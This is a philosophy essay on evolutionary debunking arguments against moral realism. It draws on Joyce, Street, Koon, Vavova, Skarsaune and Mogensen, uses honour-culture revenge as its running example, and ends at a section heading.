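# Evolution, moral disagreement and the search for a simple principle behind human values

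## What debunking arguments and generating principles are

Philosophers use evolutionary debunking arguments to attack moral beliefs. They argue that a belief loses its justification because it was caused by natural selection, which had nothing to do with whether it is true. A generating principle is a short rule that, given people's circumstances and factual beliefs, yields the varied moral judgements they make. People look for such principles to find some order in moral disagreement. Both projects begin from the fact that moral beliefs have causes.

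People disagree about whether an insult to the family calls for revenge. Among the Sarakatsan shepherds of Greece, the worst insult was to suggest that a man's daughter, sister or mother had behaved shamelessly, and violent retaliation raised his honour. In the mountain villages of Montenegro, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that people saw killing for revenge as "a moral necessity" for any man or clan that wanted to keep a decent social standing. Windzio and Baier (2023) discuss both cases in *Honor in the Wild*. Many people elsewhere think that an insult is only words and that someone who kills over one is a murderer. Cultural psychologists describe this as a contrast between honour cultures and dignity cultures. In a dignity culture, according to *Honour across borders*, a person's sense of worth hardly depends on what others think, whereas in an honour culture it needs constant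 proof and defence. People even disagree about the obvious compromise of going to the police, which some honour cultures see as a sign of weakness, according to *Who can I count on*.

The best-known explanation of the difference starts from how people make a living. Crops take many hands to grow and are hard to steal in quantity, while a few thieves can drive off a whole herd overnight. *Psychocultural Mechanisms of the Propensity toward Criminal Homicide* attributes this contrast to John Shelton Reed's work on the American South. A herder with no police nearby therefore gains a lot from a reputation for hitting back. In *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025) found that the descendants of herders still put more emphasis on revenge, in surveys and in traditional folklore.

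If this explanation is roughly right, it raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether the explanation discredits the herder's belief, the city-dweller's, or both. The second is whether the two people have different moralities or follow one rule in different conditions, something like "hit back when the protection you get from a reputation for hitting back outweighs the drawbacks".

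### How learning a belief's cause can remove its justification

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce (2006), and is quoted in Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* (2018). In Joyce's example, one pill makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes them believe he lost. A woman who has long believed that he lost discovers that someone once slipped her the "lost" pill. Napoleon did lose, and the discovery gives her no reason to think otherwise, but the pill would have given her the same belief if he had won. Joyce concludes that her belief belongs on "the dubious list" until she finds some evidence.

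Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen, 2014) contrasts it with a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that the belief is false. If a scientist learns that someone doctored the data behind a hypothesis, the hypothesis loses its support but may still be true.

The woman can check her belief against a history book, but ethics may have no equivalent. Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that moral reasons run out at some point and people fall back on intuition. If the debunker discredits that intuition, there may be nothing left to check a moral belief against.

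Kahane sets out the general form in three parts, and it fits the revenge case like this:

- **Causal premise:** natural selection explains why people believe that an insult to the family calls for revenge.
- **Epistemic premise:** natural selection does not track moral truth.
- **Conclusion:** people who hold this belief are not justified in holding it.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it may seem. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician, and that is no objection to relativity. The debunker has to show that the belief's causes included nothing that would have led the person towards the truth, and also rule out good reasons that arrived later. A man might first believe in revenge because his uncles did, then go on believing in it because he has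 thought hard about what holds a village together without courts.

However, the debunker does not need the details of the evolutionary story. Kahane thinks it is enough that some story of this kind is likely to be true. If the disposition to take revenge spread by genetic drift, which is random change in how common a trait is, the belief would be harder to defend, because drift is even more like flipping a coin.

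The epistemic premise is based on a comparison with perception. Selection plausibly favoured the ability to form beliefs about where boulders are partly because those beliefs were true. On Joyce's account, selection favoured the ability to make moral judgements only because those judgements made people more cooperative. This explanation does not require any of the judgements to be true.

Evolution might explain why people make moral judgements at all without explaining why a Montenegrin judges one way and a Londoner another. Joyce revised his pill example to deal with this. His "concept pill" makes a person form beliefs about Napoleon, but random triggers in the surroundings, none of them involving Napoleon, determine which beliefs. He thinks those beliefs are just as dubious. The revenge case fits this version better than the original, since the capacity for moral judgement evolved and a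 way of life fills in the content. The fit isn't perfect, because herding makes revenge useful and so is hardly a random trigger. The debunker therefore has to argue that usefulness has no connection with moral truth, and can't just assume it from the pill analogy.

Sinclair raises a more basic objection, that the argument is not valid as it stands. It needs a premise linking "we can explain this belief without assuming it is true" to "this belief is unjustified", and the simplest such premise is false. People are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing the belief. Sinclair also finds fault with the stronger premises that debunkers have proposed. Joyce later described the most promising debunking argument as a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof (*Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, 2013).

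Even a successful debunking argument against one side of a moral disagreement would not show that the other side is right. The city-dweller's horror of revenge also has causes, including growing up where the state punishes feuding. If those causes are equally unconnected with moral truth, both sides lose their justification, and whether revenge is wrong remains an open question.

### Global and local debunking

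Joyce's argument is a global debunking argument, meaning that it targets all moral beliefs. So is Sharon Street's, which uses much the same premises to pose a dilemma for anyone who believes in objective moral truth. Local debunking arguments target only a particular group of moral beliefs. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, for instance, argue that evolution explains away the intuition that killing someone with one's own hands is worse than killing at a distance. They count this in favour of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare.

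A local debunking argument rejects some moral beliefs and keeps others, so its proponent must explain why selection distorted only the rejected ones. For example, someone might argue that the urge to avenge an insulted sister is left over from life without police and should carry no weight. But the conviction that a sister deserves protection has an evolutionary explanation at least as good, and so, perhaps, does concern for the man who insulted her. Kahane makes this point against Greene, who asks whether people can comfortably ignore distant starving children once they know that their indifference is an accident of evolution. Kahane replies that an egoist can ask the same question about caring for anyone at all.

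### Realism, constructivism and fundamental disagreement

The claim that natural selection missed the moral truth means different things depending on what moral truth is. Moral realism is the view that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, even the attitudes people would have after reflection. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, breaks it into four theses: moral language is to be taken literally, moral claims express beliefs, at least some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on minds or language. For example, a realist holds that whether a man has a duty to avenge his sister does not depend on what his village thinks.

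Constructivism is the view that moral truths are whatever follows from our own evaluative attitudes under a suitable procedure, such as making them consistent and correcting the factual mistakes behind them. On this view, the right answer for the Montenegrin depends on what his own values imply once he has thought them through, and it could differ from the right answer for the Londoner.

Kahane argues that debunking arguments work only against people who believe in attitude-independent truth, because otherwise there is no independent truth that beliefs shaped by natural selection could fail to match. Sinclair thinks they require only that moral judgements are the kind of thing that can be justified. Both positions have some merit. A constructivist can still care where a belief came from, since a man who learns why he wants revenge may stop wanting it. But then the origin of his desire matters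 only because learning about it changed his mind.

Fundamental disagreement is moral disagreement that would remain if both sides agreed on the facts and reasoned without bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the word "radical" for disagreements that would persist in such ideal circumstances. Many moral disputes are not fundamental. If two people disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it prevents murder, their moral disagreement rests on a factual one. Other disputes may not be disagreements at all. If one society says polygamy is acceptable and another says it is unacceptable, but each means only under its own conditions, both judgements could follow from a more basic principle that everyone accepts.

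Revenge is one of the test cases. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have argued that the difference between white Southerners' and Northerners' views of violent responses to insults in the United States is a plausible candidate for fundamental disagreement, since neither side seems ignorant of any relevant fact. *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* reviews experiments in which insulted men from southern states reacted more aggressively than insulted men from northern ones. Critics answer that nobody knows what either group would think after careful and systematic reflection, and Doris and his colleagues admit that their claim is tentative.

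The Southern case is also a problem for the idea that both sides apply one rule in different conditions. Few Southerners live by herding today, and they have police and courts. If they hit back only when a reputation for it brings more protection than harm, most of them should have stopped long ago. One can save the rule by making it account for other people's expectations, since backing down harms people wherever their neighbours despise it. That is reasonable, but each such repair makes the rule less simple. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to the deterrence explanation itself and proposes a rival theory of honour.

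### Four meanings of "a simple principle behind morality"

The claim that a simple principle lies behind morality can be about the selection pressure that produced moral psychology, the social function morality serves, the rule that people's minds compute or approximate, or the principle that justifies moral judgements. Writers easily shift from one of these meanings to another, and the revenge example shows how much the meanings differ.

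The selection pressure can be very simple. Windzio and Baier summarise simulations that John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973, in which a "Hawk" always fights dangerously, a "Mouse" never does, and a "Retaliator" does so only if its opponent does first. Retaliator was evolutionarily stable, meaning that once most of a population plays it, no mutant strategy does better. So competition for survival and offspring can favour hitting back. The resulting psychology may still be complicated, because selection works on whatever is already there. Mogensen gives the example of whales, which have horizontal tails, unlike the vertical tails of fish, because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. Horizontal tails gave them no special advantage in the sea.

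Social function concerns what a norm does for the people who live under it. For revenge, Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, adapt a model that economists built to explain price wars. A challenger decides whether to encroach on an incumbent, say by stealing sheep, and the incumbent then fights or gives way. The challenger gains *b*, a number between 0 and 1, if the incumbent gives way, loses 1 − *b* if the incumbent fights, and gets nothing by staying at home. If the chance of a fight is *p*, the expected gain from a challenge is

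(1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(1 − *b*) = *b* − *p*,

so a challenge pays only when *p* is smaller than *b*. Most incumbents are weak and lose more by fighting than by giving way. In a single encounter a weak family should therefore give way. Over a long series of encounters it should usually fight, because giving way once tells every later challenger that the family is weak. Honour, in this model, is the condition of not yet having been proven weak.

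The function of honour here is deterrence. In an honour killing, a family kills one of its own members, nearly always a woman, over alleged sexual conduct. Thrasher and Handfield argue that these killings have a different function, which is to send a signal to other families in the marriage market. If they are right, even honour has at least two functions, which is a reason to doubt that morality as a whole has only one. The theory of morality-as-cooperation already assumes several functions, since it treats morality as a collection of solutions to distinct problems of cooperation.

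Very few avengers calculate *b* − *p*; the rule they have in mind is a different one. Thrasher and Handfield cite ethnographic evidence that men sometimes take revenge reluctantly, because they expect shame if they don't. The shame is useful because the whole family benefits from a fearsome reputation while one member takes the risk of earning it, but he doesn't need to know this. Among the Pathan tribes of Afghanistan, a person who shuns someone for breaking the honour code may be thinking only of his own honour, even though he is helping the tribe to keep order. Biologists would call the shame a proximate cause and the history of selection an ultimate one, and the two explanations are compatible. The proximate rule can also be complicated when its function is simple. Prison gangs, which Thrasher and Handfield treat as honour societies, often have detailed rules about who may use violence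 on whom and when.

None of this settles whether anyone ought to take revenge. The principle "Do whatever leaves people best off overall" might permit a feud where there are no police, while "Never kill anyone over words", which is just as short, forbids it. Claims about selection pressure, social function and mental rules are empirical, and a person could accept all of them and adopt either principle without contradiction. Thrasher and Handfield keep to empirical claims. They explain why honour violence may not be entirely pointless, and add that the property rights of a modern state almost certainly solve the same problem better.

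Empirical findings can still bear on justification. Derek Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude does not count for or against its being justified, and that it undermines only the argument that the attitude must be justified because everybody has it. Kahane thinks this too weak, and he seems right, because a good debunking explanation of an intuition can leave someone with no grounds for a belief that rests on that intuition alone. But removing support for a belief does not supply a principle to replace it. The empirical and justifying principles are closest under constructivism, which bases moral truth on people's own attitudes and so makes the rule by which their minds work directly relevant. Even then, getting from that rule to what is right requires the premise that constructivism is true and a decision about which procedure to apply to people's attitudes, and a study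 of how avengers think could not provide either.

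## The argument that evolution undermines objective moral truth

The best-known evolutionary argument for replacing moral realism with something like constructivism comes from the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and that realists cannot explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If they say there is no relation, they have to conclude that most moral beliefs are probably wrong. If they say that selection led our ancestors towards the truth, they are making a scientific claim that Street thinks is a bad one.

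Her argument applies to every supposedly objective truth about what is good or what people have reason to do, including non-moral ones, such as that it is bad for you to break your leg. She presents the argument as conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes. She is sceptical about the details of her evolutionary story but thinks its outline is secure enough to make the philosophical question worth asking.

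### How selection could have shaped values

Street lists six widespread judgements and then turns each one around:

| Widespread judgement | Its inversion |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| If something would benefit a family member, that is a reason to do it | That is a reason not to do it |
| We have greater obligations to help our own children than strangers | We have greater obligations to help strangers than our own children |
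| If someone has treated you well, that is a reason to treat them well | That is a reason to harm them |
| If someone is altruistic, that is a reason to admire and reward them | That is a reason to dislike and punish them |
| If someone has deliberately harmed you, that is a reason to shun or punish them | That is a reason to seek them out and reward them |

The inversions are logically possible, but a creature that lived by them would endanger itself and attack its own young, so it would leave few descendants. Biologists can readily explain the judgements on the left. The first obviously helps a creature survive. The second and third fit kin selection, in which genes spread by making animals help relatives who carry the same genes. The last three fit reciprocal altruism, in which animals help others who are likely to help them back. Street also points to chimpanzees, which seem to feel that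 a favour such as grooming calls for a favour in return. If people everywhere had held the inverted values, that would have been strong evidence that selection had not shaped human values much.

The sixth judgement is close to the shepherd's belief in revenge, but people do not inherit beliefs about insults to sisters. Selection acts only on heritable traits, and Street thinks it implausible that full evaluative judgements are heritable, because they need language and a person can step back and question them. Animals and early humans could instead inherit "basic evaluative tendencies", unreflective feelings that something is called for, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks. On her account, selection shaped these tendencies directly and full judgements only indirectly.

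People can also reject their tendencies, so Street needs to claim only that very different tendencies would have led to very different judgements. If humans had evolved like lions, males would often have felt that circumstances required them to kill another male's offspring, and the mothers would not have held it against them.

### If selection has no relation to moral truth

A realist could say that selection and moral truth have nothing to do with each other. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. There are a huge number of possible sets of values, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if the one that helped our ancestors reproduce were also the true one. On this view, most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track. Street thinks this conclusion is far-fetched and counts it against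 realism.

The obvious objection is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. They have been thinking about ethics for thousands of years and have changed their minds about a great deal. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but she denies that it lets people check their values independently. To assess one evaluative judgement, a person has to rely on other evaluative judgements, which Street compares to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. A man might give up on revenge because he sees how much suffering it causes and how many children it leaves without fathers. But his convictions that suffering is bad and that children matter also have evolutionary explanations. If most of his starting values are mistaken, testing some of them against the rest will make them more consistent but no closer to the truth.

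Scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs, so the same reasoning might seem to discredit science. Street replies that the starting beliefs in science, about things like fires and predators, are not mostly false. The contamination argument therefore works only if one has already shown that the starting beliefs are mostly false. A realist who says that selection has no relation to moral truth has more or less conceded this about moral beliefs.

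### If selection led our ancestors towards moral truth

Street thinks this is the better option for the realist. Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for speed and giraffes for long necks. On what she calls the tracking account, making certain judgements helped our ancestors survive and reproduce because those judgements were true and grasping the truth was useful.

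Her alternative is the adaptive link account, according to which evaluative judgements helped our ancestors by prompting useful responses to their circumstances. A reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap's mechanism makes it snap shut when an insect lands. In the same way, the judgement that one favour deserves another prompts us to help those who have helped us, whether or not the judgement is true.

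She argues that the adaptive link account is the better scientific explanation on three grounds:

- **Parsimony:** The tracking account requires independent moral truths, and the adaptive link account does not.
- **Clarity:** It is easy to see why an animal benefits from noticing a fire or a predator. But not every truth is worth noticing. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the ability would cost them energy. Moral truths, as many realists conceive of them, cannot burn or eat anyone, so the realist has to say why grasping them would have helped.
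- **Explanatory power:** On the tracking account, people value their survival because survival is valuable, which tells us little. The account also has trouble with false moral beliefs. People tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment, and a realist who thinks this is false cannot explain it as a perception of the truth. The adaptive link account can, since members of one's own group were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour. It can also explain why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

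Parsimony probably matters less than the other two, because realists usually have reasons for believing in moral truths besides explaining human evolution. But they still need to say how those truths affected anyone's survival, and the tracking account provides no good explanation.

Some realists hold that moral facts are natural facts of some kind, perhaps facts about what makes people flourish. Natural selection could well have favoured people who noticed such facts. Street replies that the same problem arises when we try to identify which natural facts are the moral ones. Suppose goodness is identical to one natural property, but selection has led us to care about a different one. We would rely on our existing evaluative judgements to work out what goodness is, and they would lead us to the wrong property.

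### How constructivism escapes

Constructivists can accept the adaptive link account in full. Selection, along with culture and much else, gave people their starting attitudes, and constructivists hold that moral truth depends on those attitudes. It is therefore no coincidence that people tend to value things that really are valuable. On this view, breaking a leg is bad because people are disposed to mind it and would still mind it after reflection, so our ancestors did not have to detect its badness.

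On this view, people can still make moral mistakes. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up that belief on reflection, but only by standards that his own attitudes set. If he had quite different attitudes that survived reflection, different things would be right for him. Street cites David Lewis, who accepted that people with a taste for seasickness and petty sleaze could truly call those things values, at least in one sense of the word. Many people become realists because they find this implication hard to accept.

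A critic might ask whether constructivism is also a product of thinking distorted by evolution. Street answers that the theory does not depend on human values, because aliens with completely different values could reach it by the same reasoning. Selim Berker raises a related objection, that the constructivist's belief about how moral facts depend on attitudes is also open to debunking. Koon (2024) replies in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* that nobody knows which psychological faculties produce that belief, let alone why natural selection favoured them.

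In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova doubts that people can avoid the argument just by rejecting realism. She thinks it threatens anyone who believes that morality is about more than spreading one's genes, which includes most constructivists. But constructivists, unlike Street's realist, can explain why people's attitudes are a decent guide to the truth. They hold that the truth is built out of those attitudes.

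### Joyce's version and Koon's repair

Richard Joyce reaches a similar conclusion without posing a dilemma. He claims that cooperation explains why people make moral judgements, without any need for moral facts. If we have no other evidence for such facts, nothing supports our belief in them. Street asks how beliefs that evolved in this way could match independent moral truths, while Joyce asks why we should believe that such truths exist.

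Debunkers also draw different conclusions. In *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, FitzPatrick (2017) distinguishes those who want to establish scepticism about ethics in general, among whom he includes Joyce, from those like Street, who want to show only that scepticism would follow if realism were true. Street hopes that people will keep their moral knowledge and drop realism.

Joyce's version is open to Sinclair's sunrise objection, which is that a belief can be justified even if the fact it is about did not help cause it. Koon, in an earlier paper, agrees that most philosophers reject the causal principle behind Joyce's argument, and adds that Street never clearly states the principle behind hers. Koon replaces both with a principle about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good you are at judging a subject. If you learn that a drug has impaired your mathematical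 reasoning, you have higher-order evidence about your mathematical beliefs. You can still use what you know about drugs to decide how far to trust those beliefs, but you should set the beliefs themselves aside. Philosophers call this rule the independence requirement.

Koon's argument then goes like this:

1. We have good reason to think that selection favoured our moral sense mainly for something other than producing true moral beliefs.
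2. If moral realism is true, this is evidence that our moral sense is unreliable, unless some other faculty can confirm its results.
3. No other faculty can confirm them.
4. If the independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs lose their justification.
5. So if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

The second premise is a generalisation from experience. Things that evolved for one job are useless for most others, as a heart is useless for arithmetic. There are exceptions, such as reading, which is too recent for selection to have shaped much. But you can test whether you can read by writing a note and asking a friend to read it back to you. Koon thinks ethics has no similar test.

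Koon imagines a species called the Transarcturians to show that evolutionary history can matter to justification. They feel a duty to stay out of certain "forbidden zones" on their planet, but can't say why, except that the zones are forbidden. Scientists from Earth find lead underground and work out that it was once radioactive thorium, which caused mutations in the eggs and sperm of anyone who went near. Selection therefore favoured a dread of those places.

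It seems clear that the Transarcturians should stop trusting their sense of duty, at least as a guide to objective facts. The case is a good counterexample to the view that evolutionary history can never undermine a belief. It is less convincing as a model of ethics, because the Transarcturians can offer no reason for their rule, whereas people can give many reasons why torture is wrong. Koon would reply that these seem like good reasons only because of our moral sense.

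### Third-factor replies

Street claims that a realist who sees some relation between selection and moral truth has to accept the tracking account. Several realists disagree. In a third-factor reply, something else explains both why a belief evolved and why it is true. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. He argues that selection led people to value things that promote survival, so many of their values are correct even though their ancestors did not detect goodness. Erik Wielenberg assumes that creatures like us have rights.

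Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, bases his reply on pleasure and pain. Selection led people to enjoy nutritious food, sex and their children's welfare, and people came to value these things partly because they enjoyed them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain usually bad, then selection also made these things good by making them pleasant. Skarsaune calls this match between people's values and moral truth a pre-established harmony. Unlike the tracking account, it doesn't require anyone to have perceived an existing moral truth, so he seems right that Street overlooked an option.

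Selection also influenced values in other ways, but Skarsaune thinks those influences were weaker. He notes that Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, that Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and that most people he knows reject favouring their own group. But the fact that some people reject a tendency on reflection doesn't show that it has little influence on everyone else. The feuding villagers of Montenegro, for example, continued to return ill for ill.

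Street anticipated that realists would appeal to the badness of pain. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is inclined to stop it. If not, a patient on a miracle drug could come to enjoy the sensation, and it would be odd to insist that it was still bad for him. If so, the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude after all. Skarsaune replies that this attitude is only a dislike. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel said that value was independent of people's beliefs about value, not of their likes and dislikes in this sense. If Skarsaune is right, Street's reply defeats a form of realism that few people hold.

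The more serious objection to third-factor replies is that they assume what is in question. Enoch presumably believes that survival is good because it seems good to him, but evolution would have made it seem good whether or not it was. Vavova compares this to a patient who, when his optometrist suspects that he is colour-blind, replies that his eyes must be fine because a chair is blue and looks blue to him. Koon thinks that the replies violate the independence requirement, since the only basis for linking goodness to survival or pleasure is the moral sense whose reliability is in doubt.

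Skarsaune tries to get around this by considering both possibilities, without asserting that pleasure is good. If pleasure is good, he says, realists can explain why selection did not push our values far from the truth. If it isn't, a huge number of ordinary beliefs are false, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. Scepticism would then be the right conclusion, so leading to it would be no objection to realism. This argument shows that realism can be consistent with evolution and with our having mostly true values. But it doesn't give realists what the debunker asked for, an independent reason to think that pleasure is good.

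### Whether the argument proves too much

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, grants that it seems suspect to defend moral beliefs by assuming that they are true, but she asks what rule the debunker is using to forbid it. One possible rule is that you cannot rationally keep a belief unless you have an independent reason to think it is true. This rule would also exclude beliefs based on perception, because although you can check one sense against another, you can't check all your senses at once without relying on any of them. It would exclude the theory of evolution too, since that theory depends on observation. The debunker would then be left with a general scepticism that has no special connection to ethics and doesn't depend on evolution.

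A more modest rule is to give up a belief when you have good evidence that it is mistaken. Vavova thinks the debunker can't use this rule either. To show that evolution distorted our moral beliefs, the debunker has to show that the adaptive beliefs differ from the true ones, which requires knowing something about the true ones. Her later paper restates this as a dilemma. If we may make moral assumptions, such as that pain is bad, we can use them to correct our other beliefs, but if we may make none, we have no evidence that we are mistaken.

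Koon's version of the argument is fairly good at avoiding the problem about perception, because it applies only where there is evidence of unreliability. There is no such evidence about eyesight, since selection favoured accurate vision.

Koon rejects the claim that debunkers need moral assumptions, using the example of a man called Pete who is given a black box that clicks. A physicist tells Pete that it detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete later finds out that the box was made as a metronome and thrown away because it couldn't keep time. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he has no idea what a morphic resonance field is. Koon concludes that we can learn from a belief's history that it is unreliable without assuming anything about its subject.

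Pete's case does show that this is possible. But he should distrust the box partly because detecting mysterious fields seems to have nothing to do with keeping time, whereas morality does seem to have something to do with cooperation. Koon responds that our only grounds for thinking so come from our moral sense, which we have to set aside. Vavova mentions a possible reply, based on work by Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, that someone who sets aside even the belief that pain is generally bad for creatures like us is no longer thinking about morality. She describes the dispute over which assumptions are legitimate as an impasse, and neither side has a decisive argument for its own rules.

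### Whether the argument undermines itself

Debunkers rely on principles about evidence, such as Koon's fourth premise. Critics including Vavova, Berker, Arnon Levy and Yair Levy ask why those principles are any safer from debunking than moral ones. If selection did not favor moral beliefs for matching independent moral facts, it is not obvious why it would have favored beliefs about justification for matching independent facts about justification. The argument would then undermine one of its own premises.

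Koon first points out that scientists know very little about the evolution of people's epistemic norms, which are their norms about what to believe and on what evidence. So there is not yet a good case for debunking them. But Koon doesn't want to depend on this lack of evidence, because future research might show that these norms evolved to help groups coordinate their beliefs, whether or not the beliefs were true.

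The main defence is an example in which Eric forms opinions on several moral questions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all normative reasoning, including reasoning about evidence. It seems reasonable for him to give up those opinions, but his reason for doing so relies on a principle about evidence, which the drug also makes suspect. By the critics' logic, he should therefore keep his moral opinions, which is absurd. He has more reason for doubt than before, and he should suspend judgement about both his moral opinions and the principle. Likewise, doubts about epistemic principles don't restore the justification of moral beliefs.

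Critics could still accuse debunkers of inconsistency for relying on a principle they ought to doubt. Koon replies that this objection works only against debunkers who are realists about epistemic norms, and most are not. Street is a constructivist about these norms, and Joyce is uncommitted.

Koon accepts that this defence will probably require people who give up moral realism because of the argument to give up realism about epistemic norms as well. Some people who could accept that there are no objective moral facts will find it much harder to believe that whether the fossil record supports evolution depends in any way on human attitudes.

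### Whether science settles the causal story

FitzPatrick argues that the debunker's account of what causes our moral beliefs is itself philosophically disputed. If you believe that there are infinitely many prime numbers because you followed Euclid's proof, a good explanation of your belief would include the fact that the proof is sound and that you saw that it was. Realists think that some moral beliefs have explanations of the same kind. FitzPatrick's example is the belief that the Taliban did something terrible when they tried to murder Malala Yousafzai for promoting girls' education. A realist can say that people believe this because they recognise the cruelty and injustice that make it wrong. A debunker will say that evolution and upbringing explain the belief completely, and FitzPatrick argues that biology does not settle which explanation is right.

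He accepts that natural selection did not shape our minds to detect moral truth. But it did not shape them for ten-dimensional mathematics either, and people have trained their minds to do it. Perhaps people have trained their moral faculties too.

Street had already considered a similar suggestion. She says astrophysics extends a more basic ability to model our surroundings, which selection did favour. Moral knowledge would also need a basic ability to extend, and she thinks such a specialised ability could no more arise by accident than the human eye could. FitzPatrick proposes that our ancestors already needed accurate evaluative thinking, for instance about where to live and whether to eat certain mushrooms. This is the weakest part of his case, because those judgements were about how to stay alive, and being good at them does not obviously help anyone find out which goals are worth having.

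Still, FitzPatrick is right that debunkers often claim more than they have shown. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that their central claim has two readings, one plausibly true but irrelevant to justification, and the other damaging but false. The causal premise invites this sort of confusion. Selection plausibly had some influence on moral beliefs, but a realist can accept that and still say that people have recognised some moral truths. To rule this out, the debunker has to show that the beliefs come entirely from causes unrelated to moral truth, or that reflection never had a sound starting point. FitzPatrick admits that his reply is only defensive. Realists can keep their view, but the reply gives others no reason to adopt it.

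### What follows if the argument is sound

If the argument is sound, it shows that our moral beliefs would be unjustified if moral realism were true. People can respond by giving up realism or by accepting that they have no moral knowledge. Koon quotes Shafer-Landau's remark that combining realism with scepticism is coherent but has "about zero appeal". Koon hopes that readers will give up realism.

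Some realists are more certain that torturing children is wrong than they are of any premise in the argument, so they conclude that one of the premises must be false. Koon replies that certainty is not enough. If you learn that you are probably hallucinating, you should doubt that there are geese in front of you, however real they look.

The sweeping argument does not show that any particular moral belief is false, including the belief that a man should avenge his insulted sister. It applies equally to the belief that suffering is bad, so Kahane thinks it is incompatible with using evolution to discredit only some moral beliefs. Someone who responds by becoming a constructivist can again rely on both the desire for revenge and the concern about suffering, but must then work out which of them survives reflection.

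## What an evolutionary explanation of disagreement shows

Street's argument depends on whether natural selection could have led people towards moral truth, and her critics doubt that anyone can settle this without making moral assumptions. Some philosophers think a debunker can avoid the problem by arguing from moral disagreement. But realists argue that disagreement is not evidence against moral truth if bias, self-interest or ignorance explains it.

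Debunkers' standard example comes from Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Worker bees kill their brothers, and a queen tries to kill her fertile daughters, who are her rivals. Darwin thought that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He added that such creatures would still have some feeling of right and wrong.

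Counterfactual disagreement is disagreement with the moral beliefs we would have held had we evolved differently. Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, examines the claim that, if moral realism is true, evolution implies enough counterfactual disagreement to remove the justification for every moral belief. Of the defences of this claim, he discusses those by Andreas Mogensen and Tomas Bogardus most.

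### Disagreement with people who never existed

Mogensen starts from the unease people feel when they learn that they hold a belief because of an accident of their background. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because Europe seemed more romantic. Oxford students came to believe that some truths are analytic, or true by virtue of meaning alone, and others are not, while Harvard students came to reject this distinction. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

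But a belief can depend on an accident without being doubtful. In one of Mogensen's examples, a man called Albert eats too much spaghetti, can't sleep, and goes for a walk. He finds the corner shop open at one in the morning, though he thought it closed at midnight. If he liked spaghetti less, he would still have the old belief, but that gives him no reason to doubt the new one, because he knows what evidence he would have missed. Cohen could not say anything similar about the philosophers at Harvard. Mogensen concludes that if there is a reason for doubt in such cases, it comes from disagreement.

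Nobody holds the morality of Darwin's bees, so Mogensen has to show that disagreement can matter even when it never happens. Suppose you and seventeen experts at mental arithmetic are splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, but the others all say $45. You should doubt your answer. Now suppose you foresee that they will say $45, and you use a mind-changing ray gun to make them agree with you first. You have no more reason to trust your answer than if they had disagreed. Mogensen claims more generally that if disagreement is missing only because of something irrelevant to who is right, it is as strong a reason for doubt as actual disagreement.

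Roger White objected that a merely hypothetical opponent is no threat to your belief, because someone could always disagree with you, whether or not you are right. Mogensen accepts this about bare possibilities. But it is a fact about the seventeen experts that they would have said $45, and this is more likely if your answer is wrong than if it is right.

An accident of ancestry explains why the bee people don't exist. If they did, we might have no reason to prefer our intuitions to theirs except the intuitions themselves. Mogensen argues that we should still lose confidence in ours. People trust their own moral intuitions without first checking that they are reliable, and it would be arbitrary to refuse the same initial trust to everyone else's. He adapts Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is not what matters in survival, and concludes that the mere fact that an intuition is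 mine cannot justify treating it differently.

This is the most doubtful step. The experts at the restaurant are known to be good at arithmetic, but the bee people have no record of being right about moral questions. Mogensen's principle doesn't require such a record, and he can point out that our own intuitions have no independently checked record either. But people have to start reasoning from somewhere, and starting from their own intuitions is not obviously arbitrary.

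### Bogardus's two thermometers

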